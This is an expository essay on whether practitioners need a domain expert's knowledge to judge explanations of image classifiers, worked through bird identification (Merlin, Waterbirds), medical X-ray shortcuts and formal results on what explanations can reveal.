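# Domain expertise in evaluating model explanations: must you know an expert's reasons before you inspect a model?

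## The two judgements made when someone inspects a classifier

A classifier is a computer program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. It might sort X-rays into healthy and diseased, or photographs of birds into species. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples that people have already labelled. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its labels mostly match the ones people gave.

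Merlin, the bird identification app of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, contains a classifier of this sort. According to eBird, a website where birders record their sightings, the model learned from millions of contributed photographs. It draws a box around every bird it finds in a new photograph and labels each box with a species and a score. It covers more than 8,000 species, according to Macaulay Library's *MerlinVision* page. Nobody has to specify that a Marsh Wren has a white eyebrow. The network may have learned to use the eyebrow if it helped to classify the training photographs correctly, but it may have learned to use the cattails behind the bird instead if they helped just as much.

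A test on fresh photographs shows how often the labels are right, but it may not show which of these features (properties of the input) the labels depend on. Inspecting a classifier means trying to find this out, usually with an explanation, which is any output meant to show what a prediction depends on. The practitioner, who builds, tests or audits the model, may know little about birds, and the domain expert, here an ornithologist or a seasoned birder, may know nothing about neural networks. People disagree about how much of the expert's knowledge the practitioner needs, and when.

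### Four kinds of explanation

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 Merlin users about the explanations they would want from the app. They showed each user three real Merlin results: a correct Evening Grosbeak identification, an error involving a wren that experienced birders might also make, and an error involving a Ruby-throated Hummingbird that no person would make. Each result came with four explanations. The researchers mocked these up because they had no access to Merlin's model, and they told the participants so. The mock-ups are therefore not evidence of Merlin's actual reasons, but each represents a family of methods that other researchers have run on real bird classifiers.

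A heatmap colours the regions of the photograph that counted towards the label. In the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, the practitioner takes the small grids of activity in the network's last convolutional layer, each of which records where some pattern occurs in the picture, and combines them according to how strongly each one affects the label's score:

$$L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

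Here $A^k$ is the *k*-th grid, and $\alpha_k$ is the derivative of the score with respect to that grid, averaged over all its positions. Taking the maximum with zero removes regions that count against the label. The resulting map is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, and is stretched to cover the photograph. They concede that such a map can locate a cat without making clear why the network answered "tiger cat". The method is still in use, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies it to vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

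Similar examples are training photographs that mattered to the prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, find them by estimating how the prediction would change if a given photograph were left out of the training set. Leaving out one photograph among millions hardly alters the model as a whole, but some photographs matter more than others for a particular test image. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), these photographs are likely to resemble the test image.

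A concept explanation is a list of named features, such as a long beak or black feathers, with a number for how much each counts for or against the species. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict which concepts are present and then work out the label from those predictions alone. Their bird models used 112 attributes to separate 200 species, and the most accurate of them misclassified about 20% of test photographs, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. Someone must choose the concepts before training, so such a model includes birders' vocabulary from the start, but it may also rely on other information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes "leakage", in which the final step uses extra information carried along with the concept scores, so even a sensible list misstates what the label is based on.

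Prototypes are small patches of training photographs that a network compares with new photographs. The network in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) learns ten for each species. It measures how closely some part of a new photograph resembles each prototype, then adds up the weighted similarities to reach a label. In the paper's worked example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 against a Brewer's sparrow's head. Practitioners compute heatmaps for a network that is already finished, whereas this network uses the comparisons to produce the label. The review *This looks like what?* (2025) gives this as a large part of why researchers regard these models as interpretable.

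### What the model relies on, and whether it should

Duke Today's *This A.I. Birdwatcher Lets You ‘See’ Through the Eyes of a Machine* says that even a reader who "doesn't know a penguin from a puffin" can understand how the prototype network works. Anyone can indeed see the match when the display pairs the feet of the bird in the photograph with the feet in a stored image of a sparrow. But recognizing that feet separate very few species, as one of the Merlin users did, takes some knowledge of birds.

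The practitioner has to judge what the model relies on, which is a fact about the model. Someone also has to judge whether that is a good reason, meaning a feature that properly bears on the answer for the task and setting in which the model will be used. This judgement depends on facts about birds, the circumstances in which people took the photographs, and where the model will be used. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a good reason is spurious, and many papers call it a shortcut.

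Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no improvement in explanations turns the first judgement into the second. They cite networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays partly from laterality markers, the letters that technicians place on an image to show left and right. When researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the networks' outputs shifted much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, so the networks did rely on the markers. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Yet the heatmaps displayed the markers just as they displayed cloudy patches of lung. To tell the two apart, a person had to know where the images came from and what radiologists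 examine.

Oh and Jin are mainly concerned with scientists who use a model to learn how some part of nature works. In a classifier, a good reason can simply be a reliable sign of the class, as a white eyebrow can be of a Marsh Wren without being what makes the bird one. Their point still applies, because whether a sign is reliable is also a fact about the world, which can't be established by describing the model.

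Researchers judge explanations by two standards that are easily mistaken for the two judgements. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Faithfulness bears directly on the first judgement, because an unfaithful explanation gives the practitioner the wrong idea of what the model relies on. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open problem, since researchers can only measure it through proxies, which rest on different assumptions.

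Plausibility is less closely connected to the second judgement. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), which rejects plausibility as a goal, reports that researchers often measure it by comparing the features an explanation highlights with features people have marked. The score also depends on who judges the explanation, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) includes the user's knowledge and bias in its definition of plausibility. A radiologist would find a heatmap centred on an X-ray marker absurd, but the heatmap could be entirely faithful. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive but false account of the model's reasons.

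### The wren

The second of the three results in the Merlin study is a good test case. The photograph shows a Marsh Wren, but Merlin labelled it a House Wren. (All About Birds (2024) reports that a checklist revision has since split the House Wren into several species. The common one in Canada and the United States is now the Northern House Wren.) The mocked-up heatmap covers roughly the whole bird.

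One participant, experienced in both birds and AI, could see from this how the mistake happened. The map did not highlight the areas that distinguish one wren from another. The participant's example was the white eyebrow, which a Marsh Wren has and a House Wren lacks. The field guides broadly agree. All About Birds' *House Wren Similar Species Comparison* describes the House Wren's eyebrow stripe as "indistinct" and the Marsh Wren's as more distinctive. Marsh Wrens also have black-and-white streaks down the back, which House Wrens lack, according to All About Birds' *Marsh Wren Similar Species Comparison*. eBird's *Marsh Wren* page recommends using habitat as well, because the bird rarely strays far from water.

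Now give the same heatmap to a novice, who sees that the model "looked at the bird". The colour is on the animal and not on the reeds, which seems reassuring. Nothing in the picture suggests that a small pale stripe above the eye ought to stand out, and so the novice has no reason to miss it. (Real users do not divide so neatly: experienced birders in the study also complained that the heatmaps were too coarse to be useful.)

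Even the birder's reading goes beyond what a heatmap can establish. If the map were a genuine Grad-CAM output with a grid of 14 by 14 cells, an eyebrow might fill only part of one cell, so a network that used the eyebrow and a network that used the bird's general brownness could produce much the same picture. The map also shows only what counted *towards* House Wren, and a bright white eyebrow should count against it. If the network had registered the eyebrow but given it too little weight, the map would have dropped that evidence along with everything else below zero. A second heatmap, computed for the label Marsh Wren, would be a better place to look. The birder has a real advantage in knowing which feature to ask about, but still has to investigate the model to find out whether it used that feature.

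### Three positions

On one view, practitioners should know the expected reasons before they look at any explanation. Expected reasons are the features that an expert thinks, in advance, a sound model should use. For the Marsh Wren, these are the eyebrow, the streaked back and perhaps the wetland. The argument is that an explanation shows only what a model used, so a novice who does not know which features to expect will not notice when one is missing, and will approve models that an expert would reject.

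Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, come close to this view. They propose that experts mark the important regions of an image so that developers can score heatmaps by their overlap with those regions, and they warn that developers who work without experts may be misled about the real-world value of their results. One of their experiments shows a difficulty with judging models against a list of the features experts use. They trained two networks on the same bird photographs, changing only the random starting values, and each network used only one of the two field marks that birdwatchers use to tell the species from similar ones. Judged against the full list, both networks are incomplete, even though the field mark each one uses is genuine.

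Alternatively, the practitioner can inspect the model first and then ask the expert about the findings. They will have a specific question (does it matter that the model uses this marker?) and won't need a general education in radiology. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) follows this order. A domain expert reviews the concepts that a trained model uses and marks the ones to remove, but may keep a supposedly spurious concept that will work well in practice.

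*From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) uses language models to propose explanations for patterns in tables of data. In one test, two raters without domain expertise examined 100 explanations produced after the researchers had shuffled the feature names, and flagged 80 as inconsistent with the true features. The paper still requires expert review before anyone uses the method in a new domain, because spotting an inconsistency does not establish that an explanation is correct.

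The remaining position is that testing a model's behaviour makes expert judgement of its reasons largely unnecessary. If the classifier correctly identifies Marsh Wrens in gardens and House Wrens among reeds, anyone's opinion of its heatmaps hardly matters. *UNMASK* (2026) uses such a test on text classifiers. It takes a surface cue that tends to accompany a certain label and gathers examples where the cue is present but the label would be wrong. If the model gives that label significantly more often on these examples than when the cue is absent, it is probably relying on the cue. The test requires a candidate cue and correct labels, but no opinion about what a sound model should use.

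This rests on what philosophers call reliabilism, the position that a good record of getting things right is enough to justify believing a prediction. Oh and Jin accept it for prediction, though not for claims about how the world works. They also describe a case that would be hard to resolve with tests of this kind. Suppose that, at every hospital where anyone can collect images, sick patients lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones. A model that detects posture and a model that detects disease will then give identical answers on all the available data. Only an image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would distinguish them. To produce such an image, or to find a ward where the pattern breaks, someone must already know something about the disease or about how the ward positions its patients.

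## What makes a feature spurious, and who can tell

Researchers trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It learned to detect a metal token that technicians lay on the patient so that it appears in a corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position helped the network guess how common pneumonia was at the hospital an X-ray came from. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) lists four possible complaints about this: the token has no bearing on lungs, it would mislead the network at a new hospital, no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone. Since all four are fair, a practitioner could call the token spurious without deciding which one they mean.

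Researchers often leave undecided what makes a feature spurious and who can tell. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and recorded the objections to them. In 44% of the papers the objection was that the correlation fails on new data, in 36% that the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that using it does harm, and in 18% that a person would not use it (a paper could count more than once). Only 12 papers relied on a causal definition, although that is what "spurious" means in statistics. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder", which goes a little too far. People have to choose the task and the setting, but after that, whether water is a reliable sign of a duck is a matter of fact that they can get wrong.

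### Three definitions

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) count a feature as spurious if it predicts the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data for the task. Their example is a hospital's tag on a hand X-ray that a model uses to estimate the patient's age. They add that domain expertise is "ultimately required" to decide whether a signal is spurious.

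Much depends on what "meaningful" means. A statistician might take it to mean "causal". In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is a coincidence or when an outside variable accounts for it, according to the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024). That definition is too strict for a classifier. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness. If the connection need not be causal, someone has to decide which connections are meaningful, and Adebayo and colleagues leave that to the expert.

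Their own example needs less expertise than this suggests in one way and more in another. Anyone can see that a tag is not part of a hand. But if the tag came from a children's hospital, it would have an intelligible connection to the patient's age, and a radiologist who knew everything about bones could still miss that connection without knowing where the X-rays came from.

Other researchers define a spurious correlation as one that fails to hold in another setting. Bell and Wang cite Arjovsky and colleagues, who call a correlation spurious if they do not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. This definition is easier to test, because a practitioner can compare the model's accuracy on labelled photographs from two settings. The difficulty is choosing the setting, since every correlation fails in some conceivable one and would count as spurious if the test had no limits. Bell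 and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which settings matter. A bird classifier may work well on photographs from the next city and fail on those from another continent. To choose well, the practitioner must know where people will use the model and how that place differs from the source of the training data.

A correlation can also be real and stable and still be a bad basis for a decision. Bell and Wang's example is software that detects abusive comments. Many minority groups receive a lot of abuse online, so a mention of such a group predicts abuse, and data from more websites might only confirm it. But a filter that uses this correlation will also penalize harmless comments in which people call themselves gay or lesbian. Seeing the problem requires knowing what the filter is for and whom its mistakes will hurt. It also requires a value judgment about how many harmless comments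 a website may delete to catch an abusive one, and a linguist has no special authority on that.

### Water behind a bird

Backgrounds are a standard example of a spurious feature in image classification. To study them, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs from CUB, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species, cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a new scene. The water scenes show oceans or lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The classifier labels each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Waterbirds include seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes. All other species are landbirds.

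In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 show a waterbird on land. In the test set, which has 5,794 images according to *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022), each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. A standard network's average test accuracy was 97.3% when Sagawa and colleagues weighted it to match the mix of birds and backgrounds in training. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%.

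Sagawa and colleagues reached 84.6% on the worst combination with a different method. They trained the network to reduce its error on whichever combination it did worst on, and penalized large weights so that it could not fit the training images perfectly. But someone must first sort the training images by background, which means naming the suspect feature in advance. They describe this as using prior knowledge of spurious correlations. The standard network's 60.0% is good evidence that it relied on the background, but the researchers assumed that the background is a bad reason and built the test set on that assumption.

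A little arithmetic makes the assumption visible. For a classifier that sees only the background, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a bird on water is a waterbird:

$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid\text{water})}{P(\text{landbird}\mid\text{water})}=\frac{P(\text{water}\mid\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{water}\mid\text{landbird})}\times\frac{P(\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{landbird})}$$

In the training images, the first fraction on the right is 0.95 / 0.05, so water in the background multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 19. In the test images it is 0.5 / 0.5, so water doesn't change the odds. The researchers changed only the proportions in which they pasted the birds onto the backgrounds.

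For wild birds, the fraction depends on the species and the place, and birders make an effort to learn it. All About Birds' *Building Skills*, a guide from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, lists habitat as one of four keys to identifying an unfamiliar bird, along with size and shape, colour pattern, and behaviour. It advises beginners to keep track of which birds are likely at their location and time of year. In All About Birds' *Inside Birding*, two instructors explain that experts use the same four keys.

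*Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (2025) tests a method that assumes objects and backgrounds are independent, but acknowledges that CUB probably violates this assumption because birds have different habitats. A mallard in an ordinary photograph is on a lake because mallards live on lakes, which is surely a meaningful connection. In Waterbirds, it is on a lake because the researchers put 95% of waterbirds on water. Water can therefore be a spurious feature in Waterbirds but a good reason for a classification in the CUB photographs its birds came from.

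Researchers still use the dataset. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a test of a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. The prompt contains a question about whether the image shows a landbird or a waterbird, and an instruction to ignore the background. Without that instruction, a birder would have good reason to use the background.

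A novice who has learned that backgrounds are spurious could easily misjudge Merlin. If a heatmap for a Marsh Wren lit up the cattails, the novice would report a flaw, while an ornithologist would recognize the bird's usual habitat. A novice could also make the opposite mistake with the Killdeer, a plover. Someone who associates plovers with the shore might approve of a model that uses water to identify one, but according to All About Birds, Killdeer often live far from water and turn up on lawns, driveways and parking lots.

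However, the ornithologist's approval of habitat has limits. All About Birds recommends the four keys for finding the right group of species, after which a birder may need field marks to identify the species. A model that called every small brown bird among reeds a Marsh Wren would be relying far too heavily on a legitimate clue. Habitat also helps only if the model's users photograph birds where the birds live. It would not help a rescue centre that photographs injured birds on a towel, and the model may give the centre a confident wrong answer.

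### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But a simpler system learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

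Patients with asthma who caught pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. It had presumably learned the same pattern, and they feared that it had also learned others that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model whose prediction is a sum of readable contributions, mostly from single factors. It too learned that asthma lowers the risk, but a person could see that contribution and remove or change it.

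This feature would pass the test of meaningful connection, because asthma led to intensive care, which led to survival. It could also pass a test in another setting if the second hospital treated asthmatic patients in the same way. The correlation would break only when hospitals began to act on the model. If they sent asthmatic patients home because the model rated them as low-risk, those patients would lose the treatment that had made their risk low. Comparing results from existing hospitals might never reveal this problem, because none of them would be acting on the model yet.

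Asthma is a bad reason here because the model estimates the risk of death under the care that patients actually received, whereas the hospital needs to know the risk if it sends a patient home. The same correlation would be useful to someone who only wanted to forecast next year's deaths under the present system of care.

The problem was the direction of asthma's effect, so knowing which features a doctor considers relevant would not have been enough to catch it. A doctor asked which features should matter might well name asthma, and a list of only the model's most important features would then look reassuring. A layperson who saw the direction might be suspicious, or might suppose that asthma medicine protects the lungs. A lung specialist would be more likely to guess the true cause, but someone would still have to check how these hospitals had treated their patients.

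### Pixels that mean nothing to people

In the lake and asthma cases, people can identify the feature they are arguing about. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found patterns that nobody could name. They worked partly with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and ship. For each photograph, they masked the pixel whose removal least reduced a trained network's confidence in its answer, then repeated the process until only 5% of the pixels, or about 50, remained.

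Then they trained new networks only on these remnants. A ResNet18 network labelled 94.96% of the test remnants correctly, against 95.17% for one trained and tested on whole photographs. When the researchers kept a random 5% of the pixels instead, accuracy fell to 51.27%. Four people classifying a sample of the remnants averaged 19.2%, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, compared with about 77% for whole photographs.

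The results for the new networks call for caution because the first network processed the whole photograph while the procedure was choosing which pixels to keep. The arrangement of the surviving pixels may therefore encode that network's classification, and a new network could learn to use the arrangement to label the image. This would not affect the simpler finding that the surviving pixels are enough for the original network, which labelled 94.76% of the reduced images correctly.

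Nobody can say what such a pattern is, so it is hard to say whether it has a meaningful connection to airplanes. An aeronautical engineer can judge 50 scattered pixels no better than anyone else. The patterns also kept working in the other setting for which Carter and colleagues give detailed results, a set of test photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. Accuracy fell to about 75%, but it fell equally for remnants and for whole photographs.

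Carter and colleagues call the features spurious but also valid statistical patterns of the benchmark. Both descriptions can be right if "spurious" means that a person would not use the feature, but a network's use of such features doesn't establish that it will fail. Their evidence for a practical problem is indirect. The networks needed fewer pixels to reach a given level of confidence when they were wrong than when they were right, which suggests that very sparse patterns are less trustworthy. Someone would have to test a network on photographs from another source to find out whether it fails on them.

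Some of the ImageNet remnants were easier to interpret. The network identified a pizza from the shape of the plate and the table behind it, and a giant panda from bamboo. Carter and colleagues count both as examples of overinterpretation. A zoologist might defend the bamboo for the same reason an ornithologist defends the lake.

### Who has the missing facts

Common sense works best on features that could hardly be relevant to the task in any setting. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, erased named concepts from the internal activity of image networks to find which ones a prediction depended on. They then had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, sort the concepts into relevant and irrelevant. When one network correctly recognized satellite images of annual crops, two of the five most widely applicable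 explanations were the single concepts "fairy" and "coal". Someone with no training in agronomy can find these suspicious, though the names may poorly describe what the network responded to.

Canizales and colleagues also give water in pictures of ships as an example of a spurious concept, because it is correlated with ships but not causal. As with the mallard on its lake, general knowledge can't settle whether the concept is spurious, because that depends on the pictures being sorted. Water is a helpful clue in a collection of holiday photographs, but not for a coastguard whose pictures all show the sea.

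Subject knowledge is most valuable where the answer changes from one species or disease to the next, as it does with plovers. It can also expose bad labels, which make good reasons look like bad ones. A table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as water birds. A birder would see at once that all three are land birds. A novice could notice only that the same table lists the Green-tailed Towhee as a land bird. Under those labels, a classifier that used grassland to identify a meadowlark as a land bird would be scored as wrong, even though its answer was correct.

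An ornithologist may know a bird species well without knowing how its photographs reached the training set. Suppose Merlin's model used a red plastic feeder to recognize Ruby-throated Hummingbirds. The ornithologist knows that hummingbirds visit feeders, and which other birds do. But the feeder might predict the label well mainly because contributors find it a convenient place to take pictures, in which case it would be little help to someone who saw the bird in the woods. The people who run the app are the ones to ask how many of the training photographs show a feeder and how many of the users' photographs will.

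## The argument that explanations cannot reveal errors to someone who knows nothing of the task

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that someone who knows nothing about a task can use an explanation to learn what a model does, but not whether it is right. They focus mainly on people who make decisions with a model's help, such as doctors and judges, but also discuss developers and auditors. Because their argument is formal, its assumptions are fairly easy to see.

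### The terms of the argument

Chen and colleagues write $f$ for the function that takes each input to its correct label. They call it the task decision boundary, because one can picture it as a line that separates the photographs of one species from those of another. The model decision boundary, $g$, takes each input to the label that the model gives. Model error, $z$, compares the two:

$$z(X)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(X)\neq g(X)\\ 0 & \text{if } f(X)=g(X)\end{cases}$$

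For the wren photograph in the Merlin study, $f$ gives Marsh Wren, $g$ gives House Wren, and $z$ is 1. For any single input $X$, the values of $f$, $g$ and $z$ are $Y$, $\hat{Y}$ and $Z$.

A person has their own version of each function: the label they would choose, the label they expect from the model, and whether they think the model is wrong. Chen and colleagues write these as $f^H$, $g^H$ and $z^H$. They looked at 32 studies that tested explanations on people and could sort all the studies' measures of understanding under these three headings.

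$H$ stands for the person's intuitions about the task, some of which may be false. In diagnosing prostate cancer, $H$ might include knowing where the prostate lies in a scan and that dark areas suggest a tumour. It does not include general abilities, such as telling the colours of a heatmap apart. Chen, Liao and colleagues, a different group, write in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that intuition may come from domain knowledge, earlier experience of the task or pattern recognition. $H$ can therefore be a specialist's training or something most adults know.

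Finally, $E$ is an explanation computed from $g$ alone. Grad-CAM heatmaps qualify because the method uses only the photograph and the network's activity and derivatives. Chen and colleagues also include LIME and SHAP, which score each feature's contribution to a prediction, and counterfactual examples, which are altered inputs that would have received a different label.

How much a person knows about $f$ depends on the task. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, distinguish two ways of using models. In an emulation task, such as recognizing everyday objects, people already know the right answers and the model learns to reproduce them. In a discovery task, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, people do not reliably know the answers. The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) notes that this distinction can be independent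 of expertise, since a task may be too hard for specialists as well as laypeople. But Lai and colleagues describe a continuum, and add that a model that emulates experts can lead novices to discoveries. In bird identification, for example, an ornithologist can usually say which wren is in the picture, while a practitioner who cannot faces something closer to a discovery task.

### Two theorems and an alien

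The first theorem covers a person who can see the input but not the model's label, $\hat{Y}$. An explanation computed from $g$ can then improve their understanding of the model, defined as the correlation between $\hat{Y}$ and the label they expect, $\hat{Y}^H$. Without an explanation, the two labels are independent given the input, because nothing connects the person's guess to the model. An explanation connects them because it comes from the same $g$ that produces $\hat{Y}$.

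Chen and colleagues describe the most that a perfectly rational person could learn from an explanation, and some explanations provide much less. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large family of scoring methods, including SHAP, can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The proof applies to model classes as rich as neural networks, and to identifying spurious features. So even a practitioner who knows a lot about birds may not be able to tell from a heatmap what the model relies on.

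The second theorem covers a person who can see the label. An explanation computed only from $g$ cannot then improve their understanding of the right answer or of the model's error beyond what the label has already given them. The argument for discovery tasks runs as follows:

1. The explanation depends only on the model and the input.
2. The label is the best answer that the model can give for that input.
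3. The person sees the input and the label.
4. The person has no intuitions about the task.
5. Therefore, the explanation cannot help them judge the answer.

The first premise makes the explanation independent of the truth once the model and the input are fixed:

$$E \perp (Y, Z)\mid X, g$$

The same photograph put through the same network produces the same heatmap, whichever species the bird really is. The second premise rules out cases where the model gives a poor label but the explanation contains something that would have produced a better one. A person with no intuitions therefore does best to copy the label.

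In emulation tasks, the theorem holds for a simpler reason. A person who knows the right answer and sees the model's answer can tell whether they differ without needing a heatmap.

A person and a model achieve complementary performance when they are more accurate together than either is alone. A corollary, according to Chen and colleagues, is that this is impossible in discovery tasks without some assumption about the person's intuitions. If everything the person knows about the answer comes from the model, the pair can at best match the model.

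Their illustration is an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. The model labels an article "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn from this that the model associates that string of characters with that label, as the first theorem allows. But the alien does not know what basketball or a sport is, so it cannot tell whether the association makes sense. Suppose the article is really about the finances of a company that makes basketballs, and belongs under "business". A human reader would wonder whether one word was enough to justify the label, but the alien would see no difference between this highlight and the same one on a match report.

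### Relevance and mechanism

According to Chen and colleagues, knowledge of the task can help a person judge relevance and mechanism. Relevance is whether the model uses appropriate information. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and the explanation highlights race, most people will think the prediction is more likely to be wrong. Mechanism is whether a feature affects the label in the right way. Education may well be relevant to reoffending, but one would expect more of it to lower the risk, so a prediction that a defendant will reoffend *because* the defendant is well educated is suspect.

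A model that treats asthma as protecting pneumonia patients has a faulty mechanism, as would a bird classifier that counted a bright white eyebrow as evidence for a House Wren. Many heatmaps are of little use for finding such faults because they show which parts of the input the model used as evidence, but not how it used them.

In an invented example, a bird classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 photographs. An ornithologist examines the explanation for each label and judges the reason suspicious or sound. The ornithologist finds the reason suspicious for 40% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones, so a suspicious reason is four times as likely when the label is wrong.

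| | Label wrong | Label right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious reason | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Sound reason | 60 | 810 | 870 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a label is wrong when the reason is suspicious:

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{suspicious})=\frac{0.4\times 0.1}{0.4\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9}=\frac{0.04}{0.13}\approx 31\%$$

When the reason looks sound, the chance of error falls to about 7%. A novice who sees the same explanations but can't tell which reasons are suspicious can't separate the 130 photographs from the 870, so for the novice the chance of error stays at 10% for every photograph.

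Even with a 31% chance of error, the label is more likely right than wrong, so the ornithologist should not reject it merely because the reason is bad. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes this difficulty as being "right for the wrong reason", which happens 90 times in the example. The opposite case, a wrong label with a credible reason, happens 60 times. To benefit from the warning, the ornithologist has to re-identify the birds in the 130 suspicious photographs. If they get every one right, the number of errors drops from 100 to 60. A novice who sent the ornithologist 130 photographs picked at random would expect to catch 13 errors instead of 40.

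### What the argument assumes about information

In the invented example, the explanations do contain evidence of error, but the novice doesn't know how to read it. This is easy to miss in the second theorem, which treats the model as fixed and the explanation as adding nothing beyond it.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make the point clearer by comparing people who know different amounts. They first imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the input and the label and knows exactly how inputs, labels and right answers go together across all cases. If $R$ is the best average score that such a person can achieve with the information listed, then

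$$R_{X,\hat{Y},E}=R_{X,\hat{Y}}$$

The explanation adds nothing for a person who already has the information it reworks. At the other extreme, a person knows nothing about how inputs or labels relate to right answers, and Guo and colleagues conclude that this person has no grounds for assessing the label or the explanation. To help this person, the explanation would have to include direct information about the truth, such as the probability that the label is correct.

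On this account, explanations help people who know something about the task but can't extract everything from the raw input. An ornithologist with a perfect eye and unlimited time would learn nothing about the bird from a heatmap, but a busy one might notice a mistake they would otherwise have missed.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, a task people are bad at. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Random highlights can't have helped anyone find the model's mistakes. Perhaps they just made people more willing to follow a model that outperformed them, which the second theorem allows. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, which they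 do well unaided, and no explanation raised accuracy by more than about one point.

The argument also does not apply to explanations that depend on more than the model. The similar examples that Koh and Liang's method finds are training photographs that people have labelled. An alien who saw the basketball article beside a dozen others with their correct topics would learn about $f$ from the people who assigned those topics. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend including information about $f$ and $z$ in explanations, such as how accurate the model is when a certain word is important to its answer. If told that labels based on a perch are wrong 31% of the time, the novice would know as much about the risk in those cases as an ornithologist who found perches suspicious.

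Even if the label is the model's best answer, it does not show how close the decision was. If a network scores House Wren at 51% and Marsh Wren at 49%, a practitioner may reasonably suspect an error, because they know that classifiers tend to make more mistakes on close calls. They may have learned this from working on X-rays or spam, and it is unclear whether Chen and colleagues would count it as an intuition about the task. But anything the viewer knows that is correlated with the model's errors could make an explanation useful, so their argument shows only that the viewer needs some knowledge, possibly much less than an expert has.

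### How little knowledge can be enough

Fok and Weld give an example where it is very little. A model judges whether a maze has a way out, and explains a "yes" by drawing the route. Someone who would have taken a long time to solve the maze can check the route quickly. They need to know what counts as a valid path, for example that it can't go through a wall, but they need no skill at mazes. (The check works only in one direction, because a faulty route does not prove that the maze has no exit.)

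Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They list 29 tasks from earlier experiments, and in the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people and models together beat either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the model's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, although Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification.

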